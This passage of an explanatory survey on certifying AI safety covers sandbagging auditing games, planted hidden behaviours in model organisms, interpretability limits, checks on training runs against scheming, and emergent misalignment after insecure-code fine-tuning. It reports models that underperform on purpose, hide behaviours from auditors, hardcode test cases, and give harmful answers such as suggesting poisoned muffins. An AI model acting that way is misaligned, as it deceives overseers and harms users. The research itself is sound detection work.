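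*Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a harder game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A red team prepared five models. Some did badly on certain evaluations unless the prompt contained a password, while others were harmless decoys. A blue team had ten methods for telling them apart. Reading transcripts and prompting the models to admit to sandbagging both failed, because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate weaker models very closely. Probes did better at first, but the red team then gave models odd habits, such as switching languages, which set off false alarms and made the blue team trust the probes less.

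The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly using prompting and probes, and two once it could fine-tune them. Fine-tuning on a single correct example from an evaluation restored full performance every time. It also improved the harmless models, so it did not reliably reveal which models had been sandbagging. The institute notes that real sandbagging might be easier to catch, since a deceptive model would probably have to reason about when to underperform.

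Human audits are hard to repeat because auditors who know the answer cannot take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of one language model, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained each model not to confess using one of two methods, which produced 56 models. The agent tried each tool on each model 16 times, and an attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses named the behaviour.

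With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the audited model. It used a second language model to write many different openings, which the audited model continued, and the agent read the results. Inspection tools helped mainly on the easiest models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. These models had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, inspection tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

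For example, some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In 16 attempts on one of these models, the agent found the behaviour once by conversation, eight times with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features pointed towards AI governance, and 15 times with generated openings. No inspection tool helped the agent find another behaviour, which was giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When the researchers had the model write messages in the user's role, it wrote as users who claimed to work there, which led the agent to the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

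Part of the difficulty was that the agent did not always use the evidence well. In one case, a model faked solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features in the model related to the problems' input and output formats, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Better auditors might get more from the same tools, so these results depend on the agent's skill as well as the methods.

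*AuditBench* may be too easy for another reason. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training could be more diffuse. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that an auditor's success at identifying planted biases from outputs alone correlated at 0.79 with how often the model mentioned the bias. The pattern was similar when the auditor also had inspection tools. High scores in auditing games may therefore partly reflect how much the audited models disclose.

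The success rates are also not enough to certify a model. All 56 models had a planted fault, so the experiment does not measure how often the agent would flag a good model. Suppose inspection catches 47% of bad models and, as in the earlier illustration, flags 10% of good ones. A pass would lower the risk that a model is bad from 1 in 500 to only about 1 in 850, still above a limit of 1 in 1,000.

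### Inspection before release

Developers describe their checks on a new model in a *system card*, a technical report that accompanies it. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a chapter analyzing the model's internals. The chapter includes large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, which is close to the feedback during training that Hubinger wants.

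*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card's methods, describes how Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Researchers then used gradients to find which features affected the model's behaviour. The labels on these features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". This method can help explain a worrying action researchers have already seen, but it doesn't give a failure rate to compare with a limit.

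Anthropic's overall judgements rely more on behaviour. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, citing an automated assessment of the model's actions. In the card for the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are also behavioural evidence. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

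### How far to trust a reading

Sparse autoencoders also have an underspecification problem. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts learn different sets of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this instability among the method's failure modes. If both sets reconstruct the activations about equally well, their scores do not show which one better describes the network. An auditor who finds no feature for deception in one set might find one in the other. Training several autoencoders and keeping only the features that recur would remove some that result from the random start, but it could also remove a feature that matters to the audit.

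Some methods also give plausible interpretations of networks that have never been trained. Such a network has random weights, so the apparent meaning must come from the inputs, the method or the person reading the results. Researchers can control for this by applying the same method to an untrained copy and counting only what the trained network adds, as Gröger and colleagues did when they used shuffled data to correct similarity scores between models.

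Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once thought interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now expects that, barring a breakthrough, neither inspection nor behavioural testing will provide them for systems far more capable than people. One obstacle to inspection is *superposition*, in which a network spreads a concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Another is that researchers cannot check their explanations against a known correct account of what the network is doing. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules alongside their cleaner mechanisms.

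Nanda's most important objection for certification is that researchers who find no mechanism for deception in a model may have missed it, although finding one does tell them something definite. It is unclear whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough to rule out such a mechanism. Some of Nanda's critics reply that researchers could run only the part of the model they understand. That would work in principle, but the understood part would have to be good enough to use on its own, and current explanations fall far short of that.

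Superposition would matter less if most neurons turned out to have one main function. Researchers could then interpret the neurons, which are part of the model itself, instead of relying on a learned dictionary that depends on its random initialization.

Even if most of a model's neurons were readable, it would be hard to show that a harmful behaviour is absent. Suppose the behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and each independently has a 90% chance of being readable. The chance that all 20 are readable is only about 12%. An auditor might become suspicious after reading some of them, but would need to know far more to rule the behaviour out. Neurons that are harmless individually might also combine to do something harmful.

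### What inspection adds to behavioural testing

If every theory of training failed, developers would still need to check each model, but they would not have to examine its internals. Two models that give the same output for every possible input are equally safe to use, even if they differ internally. Inspection is therefore useful only for what it reveals about how a model behaves on untested inputs, and its advocates have to show that it reveals this better than further testing would.

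Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured that difference directly. They fine-tuned 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on some of ten listed facts. A third of the models also learned to state the true rule, a third learned to state a false rule based on different facts, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with one extra kind of evidence, and predicted 90 others.

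The extra evidence was either the model's own explanation or the output of an inspection method. The best inspection method was a form of *gradient attribution*, which estimates how strongly each part of the input pushes the output towards yes or no. The table gives the percentage of decisions the auditor predicted correctly.

| Explanations the model learned to give | Ten decisions only | With the model's explanation | With gradient attribution | With a sparse autoencoder |
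|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 74.9 |
| True | 73.0 | 81.8 | 79.4 | 72.0 |
| False | 75.0 | 73.1 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

Inspection beat the model's explanation when the explanation was missing or false, which is when a developer would most want inspection. But its gain over the ten decisions alone was under five points. Circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. Zhong and colleagues found that the weaker methods mostly picked up which facts were in the input, whether or not the rule used them. Sparse autoencoder scores were no better than chance at distinguishing the facts in the rule from the other facts.

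They also proved a limit on what any inspection method can add. Let I be the information, in natural units, that the method's output provides about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the decisions and explanations. Then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

If I is 0.005, the gain is at most five percentage points. If the tests already reveal everything the inspection does, both I and the gain are zero. Gradient attribution's advantage was about ten points when the auditor saw only three decisions, and it shrank as the auditor saw more, which suggests that inspection helps most when tests are scarce. The exact figures may not carry over to large systems, because the experiment used simple rules in a small model and the auditor could not choose its own questions.

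A developer who draws three million requests at random from real use and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. That conclusion requires the tests to resemble future use, the developer to recognise every failure, and the model to behave the same way in testing as in use. The models in the sandbagging game did not meet the last condition, which is why reading their answers revealed so little.

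Evidence from inside a model may not be enough to get people to act. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people will rarely take costly steps, such as withdrawing a model, because a probe fired or a tool decoded suspicious reasoning. In that view, inspection helps most when it leads auditors to an input on which the model does something plainly wrong. The argument is about whether evidence persuades people, not whether it is correct, and a developer could still respond privately to a weaker signal. But a certificate also has to persuade people outside the company.

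Inspection can also help researchers check whether a test is valid. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic looked for activations suggesting that the model recognised a test without saying so, then suppressed them to see whether its behaviour changed. If a model then behaves worse, its earlier test results may overstate how well it will behave in use. If its behaviour stays the same, those results are more credible, provided the researchers found and suppressed all the relevant activations.

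## The case for using theory and inspection together

Theories of training cannot yet predict whether a model will behave dangerously, and inspection cannot reliably rule out dangerous behavior. Some researchers therefore think each approach needs the other. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, because both fields study the same system at different levels. They describe a third level, psychology, which covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals, and think researchers will probably need all three.

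### What each field could supply

Inspection methods depend on assumptions that nobody has derived from how networks learn. Simon and colleagues list four: a network stores each feature as a direction in its activations, a mechanism is located in an identifiable part of the network, each feature matters for only a small share of inputs, and networks build complex computations from simpler ones.

A simple probe works only if the network represents the feature as a direction. Suppose a network represented red pictures as +1 or −1 along a direction, depending on their shade, and blue pictures as 0. No single cut-off separates red from blue, so a probe for redness could fail even though the network was using it. If a theory could predict when features form as directions, auditors would know when a probe's failure means that the feature is absent.

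Theorists need inspection to find out what there is to explain. Interpretability researchers discovered *induction heads*, a type of attention head that continues repeated sequences. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. If a text has already mentioned "Marie Curie" and "Marie" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Curie". Theorists have since modeled mathematically how induction heads form, but it is hard to see how anyone would have predicted these heads from the equations of gradient descent alone.

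### Predicting, intervening and designing

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sets three goals for a science of training, each harder than the last. Researchers should be able to *predict* a property of a model before its training run ends, and ideally before it begins. They should be able to *intervene* when a run is heading toward a bad result. Eventually, they should be able to *design* a training process that reliably produces the properties they want.

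Prediction works best for loss. Developers forecast it from scaling laws and investigate early if a run departs from the forecast. Biderman and colleagues cite work on predicting which passages a large model will memorise. Checkpoints, copies of the large model saved during training, gave better predictions than smaller, fully trained models, but neither predicted memorisation well enough to solve the problem.

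They do not want developers to wait for a complete science. It would supplement practical safeguards, they write, and not replace them.

Intervening requires measurements during the run, but most studies of circuits examine one model, often at a single checkpoint, which can mislead. Researchers found that neurons that respond to only one class of output, which had once looked ideal for interpretation, harm performance and are left over from early training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a mechanism that was easier to see early in training. A language model fell below chance for part of its training because it was already copying repeated names while the computation that later suppresses the copying was still weak. When the researchers gave the early model the suppressing weights from the mature one, its behaviour moved partway towards that of the mature model.

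### Measuring complexity during a run

*Developmental interpretability* uses singular learning theory to decide what to measure as a network learns. Its main instrument is the local learning coefficient λ, the complexity term in the free-energy formula. Take a network with weights w* and consider all nearby settings whose loss is within ε of its own. As ε shrinks, their volume is roughly

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

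where c is a constant. For example, suppose a network has two weights, u and v. If its loss is u² + v², the settings within ε form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If its loss is (u + v)², the weights can move in opposite directions without any effect. The settings then form a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Both networks have two weights, but in the strip the data pin down only their sum.

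Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a large network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint, they run gradient descent with added random noise and a pull back towards w*. They record the loss as the weights wander, then calculate

λ̂ = nβ·(average loss of the samples − loss at w*),

where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss. If nβ is 1,000 and the average loss is 0.05 above the starting point, the estimate is 50. A lower estimate means that the weights have more freedom to move without making predictions worse. As Barez and colleagues point out, λ can differ between models with the same training loss, which is useful when many models fit the data.

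Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ in a language model with about three million weights. They used plateaus in the curve to divide training into stages, then ran other tests to find out what the model learned in each.

| Training steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which word tends to follow each word |
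| 900–6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous word developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| After 17,000 | No significant change |

A smaller transformer, which learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input, shows why this might matter for safety. After step 40,000, it kept improving on typical problems but got worse on problems with unusually large inputs. Average performance did not reveal the decline, but λ fell over the same period.

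Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages with other seeds. However, λ shows only that something has changed, so they needed the other tests to find out what it was. They expect clear plateaus only for large changes, such as learning to use examples in the input.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured λ for one attention head at a time by holding all other weights fixed. Heads with the same function followed similar curves during training. Those that applied a simple rule, such as matching brackets, ended with lower values than those that memorised phrases. Two induction heads had nearly identical values on general text but different values on code. The researchers then removed each head in turn and confirmed that one of them mattered more for punctuation and special characters.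 They hope measurements like these may eventually replace detailed analysis of every head. For now they trust only the order of the estimates, because nobody knows the true value of λ for a transformer.

Reliable estimates are harder to get from larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how a language model with about a billion weights matches brackets. They identified the circuit responsible by intervening on the network, then measured the loss around each of the model's 144 components at 154 checkpoints. As the model came to depend more on a component, the loss around that component's weights tended to get steeper. The median rank correlation between the two changes was 0.51, but much of it came from a trend shared across the whole model.

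The standard sampler also failed at this scale. It moved weights by several times their own size and changed the model's predictions when the pull towards the checkpoint was weak. A pull strong enough to prevent this made the estimate reflect the pull instead of the data. Ji and colleagues conclude that geometry alone cannot identify which computation has changed.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

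*Patterning* works in the opposite direction. The developer starts with a structure they want inside the network and calculates which training data would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, base the method on *susceptibilities*. A susceptibility is the rate at which a measured property of the network changes as one training example is given more weight. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, explain that this rate equals a covariance, so researchers can estimate it by sampling around an existing model instead of retraining for every example. For small changes,

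Δμ = χ·Δh,

where Δh lists the changes in the weight given to each example, χ contains the susceptibilities, and Δμ lists the resulting changes in the network. The developer picks the Δμ they want and solves for the smallest Δh that produces it.

When two rules fit the data equally well, the free-energy formula implies that raising one rule's complexity, λ, by one multiplies the odds in favour of the other by n, the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, a small change in λ could therefore decide which rule a Bayesian learner adopts. Giving more weight to examples that raise λ more for the colour rule than for the shape rule should favour the shape rule.

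Wang and Murfet tested this on networks that judged whether strings of brackets were properly nested. They left strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, out of the training data. A network could therefore label every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and used the measurements to design two new training sets, in which both rules gave the same label to every added string. They then trained 100 networks on each set.

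| Training set | Rule it should favour | Average accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Neither | 31.0% |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | Counting | 0.4% |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | Nesting | 49.7% |

All 100 networks trained with the "almost nested" strings learned to count. This is impressive control, since both rules give the added strings the same labels, but it produced the rule that a developer would not want. Even if the runs were independent, 100 out of 100 would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of runs learn the other rule. They were not fully independent, because the researchers combined ten seeds with ten orderings of the data.

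Wang and Murfet chose the strings in the set meant to favour nesting to make the counting rule more complex. Instead, λ fell for both rules, and more for nesting. Many networks still used the counting rule. They suggest the changes to the data may have been too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones.

The researchers had more success with induction heads in a language model of three million parameters. When they gave no weight to the words that most strongly engaged these heads, the heads almost never formed. When they gave those words four times the usual weight, the heads formed sooner, and often three appeared instead of one or two.

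*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the method to a much larger *reward model*, a nine-billion-weight network that scores answers during reinforcement learning. In open preference datasets, the longer of two answers is preferred 56–63% of the time, and reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference for length. The researchers reweighted the existing comparisons and retrained the model to reduce such biases.

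Patterning is the clearest example so far of using theory and inspection together. Theory provides the equation, but Wang and Murfet had to measure finished networks to fill in its values. They also knew both rules in advance, which a developer may not, and could test which rule each network had learned.

### Outside assessment of training runs

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that outsiders should examine how developers train their most advanced models. The main concern there is *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Tests of the final model will miss scheming if the model avoids misbehaving where people might catch it and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. An earlier checkpoint might be less careful or easier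 to understand.

Apollo Research proposes starting with tests of checkpoints, which require access to the models' written reasoning but not to the training data. Assessors with more access would examine the fine-tuning examples, the reinforcement learning tasks and the model's attempts at them. This would help them find out whether training had rewarded a worrying behaviour they saw in a test.

They would also review the developer's decisions. A developer who notices alarming reasoning might add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. This may be sensible once, but doing it repeatedly could teach the model to hide the problem. The final model's training data would not show how often the developer had done this.

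The work could run alongside training, so it need not delay a release. The main obstacles are trade secrets and the lack of an established method. Apollo Research suggests starting with old runs, or with the data between two nearby checkpoints that behave differently. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that a scheming model might emerge without showing signs at any checkpoint.

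### Earlier inspection or less of it

These measurements examine individual models, even if the models are only partly trained. Estimating λ requires the weights of a particular checkpoint, and a test of that checkpoint describes that run. If the combined approach succeeds, inspection will happen earlier in training but will still be necessary.

A supporter of theory could reply that a mature theory would reduce inspection to a few measurements that take little compute. Developers already compare loss with a forecast and investigate only when the two diverge. A theory that predicted how λ normally changes during training, with a margin of error, could allow a similar check on a network's internal development.

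Several modest readings could together provide strong evidence. Suppose each one catches 80% of bad models and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, as in the earlier illustration. If a model passes one reading, the risk that it is bad falls from 5% to about 1.2%. If it passes three readings whose errors are independent, the risk falls to about 0.06%, which is within a limit of 0.1%. But if all three miss the same bad models and flag the same good ones, the risk stays at 1.2%. This could easily happen if the readings measure the same quantity at three points in a run. And with independent errors, about 27% of good runs would fail at least one reading, so fully investigating every failure would take a lot of work.

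*Lagged Coupling* (2026) gives some support to the idea of early readings that take little compute. Probes recovered their target information almost perfectly from step 1,000 in models of every size tested. But steering along the probes' directions to change the models' behaviour had no effect in 43 of 48 cases and did harm in four. An early reading might therefore reveal a problem without giving the developer a way to fix it.

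A measurement that is easy to take could replace detailed inspection only if theory connected it to the behaviour that worries the developer. Wang and Murfet say that the connection between the quantities they measure and safety still needs study. Without that connection, a developer who got an unusual measurement would have to inspect the model in detail to find out what it meant, and a normal measurement would provide little assurance.

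## Can a model's behaviour be predicted from its training data?

Researchers could try to predict a model's behaviour directly from its training data, without first working out how internal measurements relate to behaviour. Fine-tuning is a good setting for testing this, because the datasets are often small enough to read and researchers can feasibly repeat the experiment with many datasets and models.

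### An accidental finding

In early 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Each example paired an ordinary request, such as writing a function to copy a file, with an answer that contained a security flaw. No text in the data identified the code as insecure.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how researchers tested whether a model could describe its own tendencies. The fine-tuned model rated its code 15 out of 100 for security and itself 40 out of 100 for alignment with human values. The second score made the researchers curious, so they asked the model about subjects unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised the Nazis, and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave malicious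 answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

Betley's team surveyed researchers who did not know the result, and those researchers did not expect it. When some people later said the result was obvious, Owain Evans of Truthful AI told one of them about the survey, in an exchange quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, cites the same survey as evidence of critical gaps in the understanding of alignment.

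Emergent misalignment is another case of two rules that fit the same data. A model that writes bad code only when someone asks for code fits all 6,000 examples, and so does a model with a general tendency to harm users. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got similar results by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

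They suggest that pretraining teaches a model many kinds of character. Making a malicious character more prominent lowers the loss because it makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, but it also brings out the character's other traits. This plausibly explains why the model learns the broad rule instead of a narrower one. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and a useful theory would have to provide one beforehand.

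Inspection gave an earlier warning than behavioural testing here. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers first appeared when 25% to 75% of the data was bad, depending on the subject.

### Where the misbehaviour appears

Emergent misalignment is uneven, and part of the pattern is predictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran 822 test prompts through models before fine-tuning them. For each prompt they computed

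d = 1 − cos(h, c),

where h is the list of activations for the prompt, c is the average list for the prompts in the fine-tuning data, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. A small d means that the network represents the prompt much as it represents the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful data and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 100 for "evilness".

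Prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer was −0.73, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed and 1 means they match. For the untuned models it was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not simply more provocative. Li and colleagues reported the network layer with the strongest correlation, which they could identify only after training, but the pattern held across many layers.

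This calculation predicts where misbehaviour will appear once a developer knows that the data are harmful. It cannot show whether they are harmful, because its main version uses only the prompts, so a dataset with the same questions and correct answers would give the same distances. The method in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit. Activations recorded before fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in how well models later behaved on different questions, but the researchers needed scores from fine-tuned models to fit the prediction.

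Apparently trivial features of the data, such as format and length, also matter, so a forecaster who considers only what the data means would miss their effects. When Li and colleagues changed the format of their datasets but kept the content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect disappeared when the researchers evened out the length of the answers.

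### Forecasts from earlier fine-tuning runs

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, the largest test of forecasting so far, with more than 5,000 questions. For each question, the forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets will increase the frequency of one of 16 failure modes, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

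To see which failures actually emerged, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode. Each question had four options, one of them misaligned, and the model answered it 20 times. A failure counted as emerging if the rise in misaligned choices was statistically significant and larger than harmless fine-tuning usually causes in the same model. The final test used the five most capable models and nine datasets that the researchers had kept out of the fitting. Failures emerged in 95 of its 426 cases, or 22%.

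The main score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the forecaster assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Leading language models that simply read a sample of the data and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448.

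Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem into four signals. An AI agent reads part of the dataset and writes a short report on anything in it that might corrupt a model. A second language model uses the report to score how coherently the data push towards each failure mode. The method also uses information from earlier fine-tuning runs and from a test of the untuned model.

| Signal | Meaning | Weight |
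|---|---|---|
| Base rate, r | How often this failure emerged in earlier runs | +0.96 |
| Coherence, c | How coherently the data push towards this failure | −0.50 |
| Spillover, m | The dataset's highest coherence score for any failure | +2.40 |
| Prior tendency, t | How often the untuned model picks the misaligned option | −0.19 |

A logistic regression combines them:

p = σ(−1.97 + 0.96r − 0.50c + 2.40m − 0.19t),

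where σ is the same function that turns a probe's output into a probability, and each signal is in standard deviations from its average. The researchers chose the weights that best fitted earlier results. If all four signals are average, the forecast is about 12%. If both coherence and spillover are one standard deviation above average, it rises to about 48%. The negative weight on coherence looks odd, but the two data scores are almost copies of each other (their correlation is 0.97), and leaving coherence out made the forecasts no worse.

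This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801, meaning it ranked the riskier case higher about four times in five. The average squared gap between its forecasts and the outcomes was 0.134, better than the roughly 0.173 expected from always forecasting 22%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well using the same four signals, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that its average squared gap was 0.206.

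Reading the data improves prediction. Without the two data scores, AUROC dropped to 0.736, and the drop was larger in comparisons between datasets within a single failure mode. The base rate alone scored 0.713 overall but was useless for those comparisons, because it is the same for every dataset.

The forecaster provides much less information about the particular model. Only the prior tendency depends on the model, and its weight is small, so Chen and colleagues describe their method as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. In their breakdown of the training results, how particular models reacted to particular datasets accounted for up to 40% of the variation, more than any other source. A developer who wants to certify one model needs to predict that reaction. The 426 test cases also come from only 27 fine-tuned models, and when the researchers divided the models and datasets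 differently, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

If the signals identify what causes a failure, removing the examples they flag should prevent it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ordinary conversations, and their method removed 244 of them. The results below are the average rise in misaligned choices after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | All 1,000 kept | 244 removed by forecast | 244 removed at random |
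|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

On GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better than the forecast, and the researchers have no tested explanation. The filtered model also did not behave clearly better in long conversations with an AI auditor. The signals are therefore correlated with failure but may provide little information about its cause.

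### Teaching one trait and getting another

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) asked how far training for one trait would shift others, whereas Chen and colleagues asked whether a failure would emerge. They studied 24 traits, including cooperation, risk-taking, narcissism and power-seeking, in three models. Hunter, Terry and colleagues brought out each trait in up to four ways: telling the model to show it, putting eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded it. They then measured all the other traits and called any change "spillover".

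Some of the spillover was unwelcome. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what correlations between traits in people would have predicted. Fine-tuning a model to say that it is sentient increased its tendency towards self-preservation even more.

The researchers compared several ways to predict the spillover from fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between prediction and result.

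| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other models on the same trait | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on the other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

The best predictor requires training and testing other models. That could still save a developer money, since a small model might stand in for a large one, but the developer would have to run an experiment either way. A rank correlation of 0.71 also accounts for only about half of the variation in rank order. Some of the rest may be chance, because the researchers used one seed for each run.

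Even the 0.71 may overstate how well the method works. All three models learned from the same examples, and an answer that demonstrates one trait usually shows signs of others. The models might agree partly because they all picked up on those signs.

The forecast based on average effects, which scored 0.58, ignores which trait the developer is teaching, so much of the predictable spillover seems to come from fine-tuning itself. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average shift closely followed the difference between that model and its own pretrained version, as if almost any fine-tuning undid some of its earlier post-training. A forecaster who looked only for suspicious content in the new data would miss this effect.

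Claude Opus 5.5 had access to the test questions and scoring rules, but not to results from earlier runs. Chen and colleagues also found that such results help. When they gave leading models the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same data, AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Their logistic regression did even better, although it used no results for the dataset in question, so a developer may not always have to train a stand-in model.

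### Simulating fine-tuning in the untuned model

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how a dataset would affect a model before training the model on it. They studied *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a preference from data that never mention it. For example, even after people and language models have removed every reference to pandas from a dataset, training on it may make a model name the panda as its favourite animal more often.

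Their method has three steps. They run the training examples through the untuned model and average the activations at the last word of each example, layer by layer. They then ask the untuned model a test question and add this average to its activations:

a′ = a + k·h̄,

where a is the activations for the question, h̄ is the average for the dataset, and k sets the strength. Finally, they count how often the altered model gives the answer they are looking for. The weights never change, and the method takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

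The table compares the forecasts for the language model Qwen3-14B with what happened. The first four rows cover datasets that favour a particular answer. The rest show how often the model responded unsafely to hostile prompts. All figures are percentages.

| What the researchers measured | Untuned | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Favours the UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
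| Favours Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| Favours New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |
| Unsafe, after harmless instructions that touch on safety | 40.8 | 47.3 | 41.9 |
| Unsafe, after other harmless instructions | 40.8 | 52.1 | 44.9 |
| Unsafe, after secure code | 40.8 | 45.1 | 47.9 |
| Unsafe, after insecure code | 40.8 | 44.9 | 45.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are impressive because keyword searches and a language model that read the data both failed to find any bias. The forecast for Reagan got the direction right but was far too low, at 22%, when the model actually named Reagan almost every time.

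The forecast was that the preference for New York would rise, but it fell. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also reduced the preference, to 0.8%, so the fall was apparently another general effect of fine-tuning. Adding an average of the data to the activations could not reproduce that effect.

The safety forecasts were off by 4.0 percentage points on average, but the true changes were so small that predicting no change at all would have been off by only 4.2. The method also ranked the datasets in the wrong order. It gave its highest forecast to one of the sets of harmless instructions, but secure code raised the unsafe rate most.

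The strength, k, is also hard to choose in advance. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a range of values and reported the best result, but a developer would have to choose one without knowing the outcome. In the test with instructions that touch on safety, the forecast was 43.3% at a strength of 1, 47.3% at 2 and 0.5% at 3, where the model stopped producing sensible text.

The method also needs the model's activations, so an outsider cannot use it on a model whose developer keeps the weights private. It is a form of inspection applied before fine-tuning. If it worked reliably, one inspection of a pretrained model might help predict the behaviour of many later versions.

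### Data that pass a careful reading

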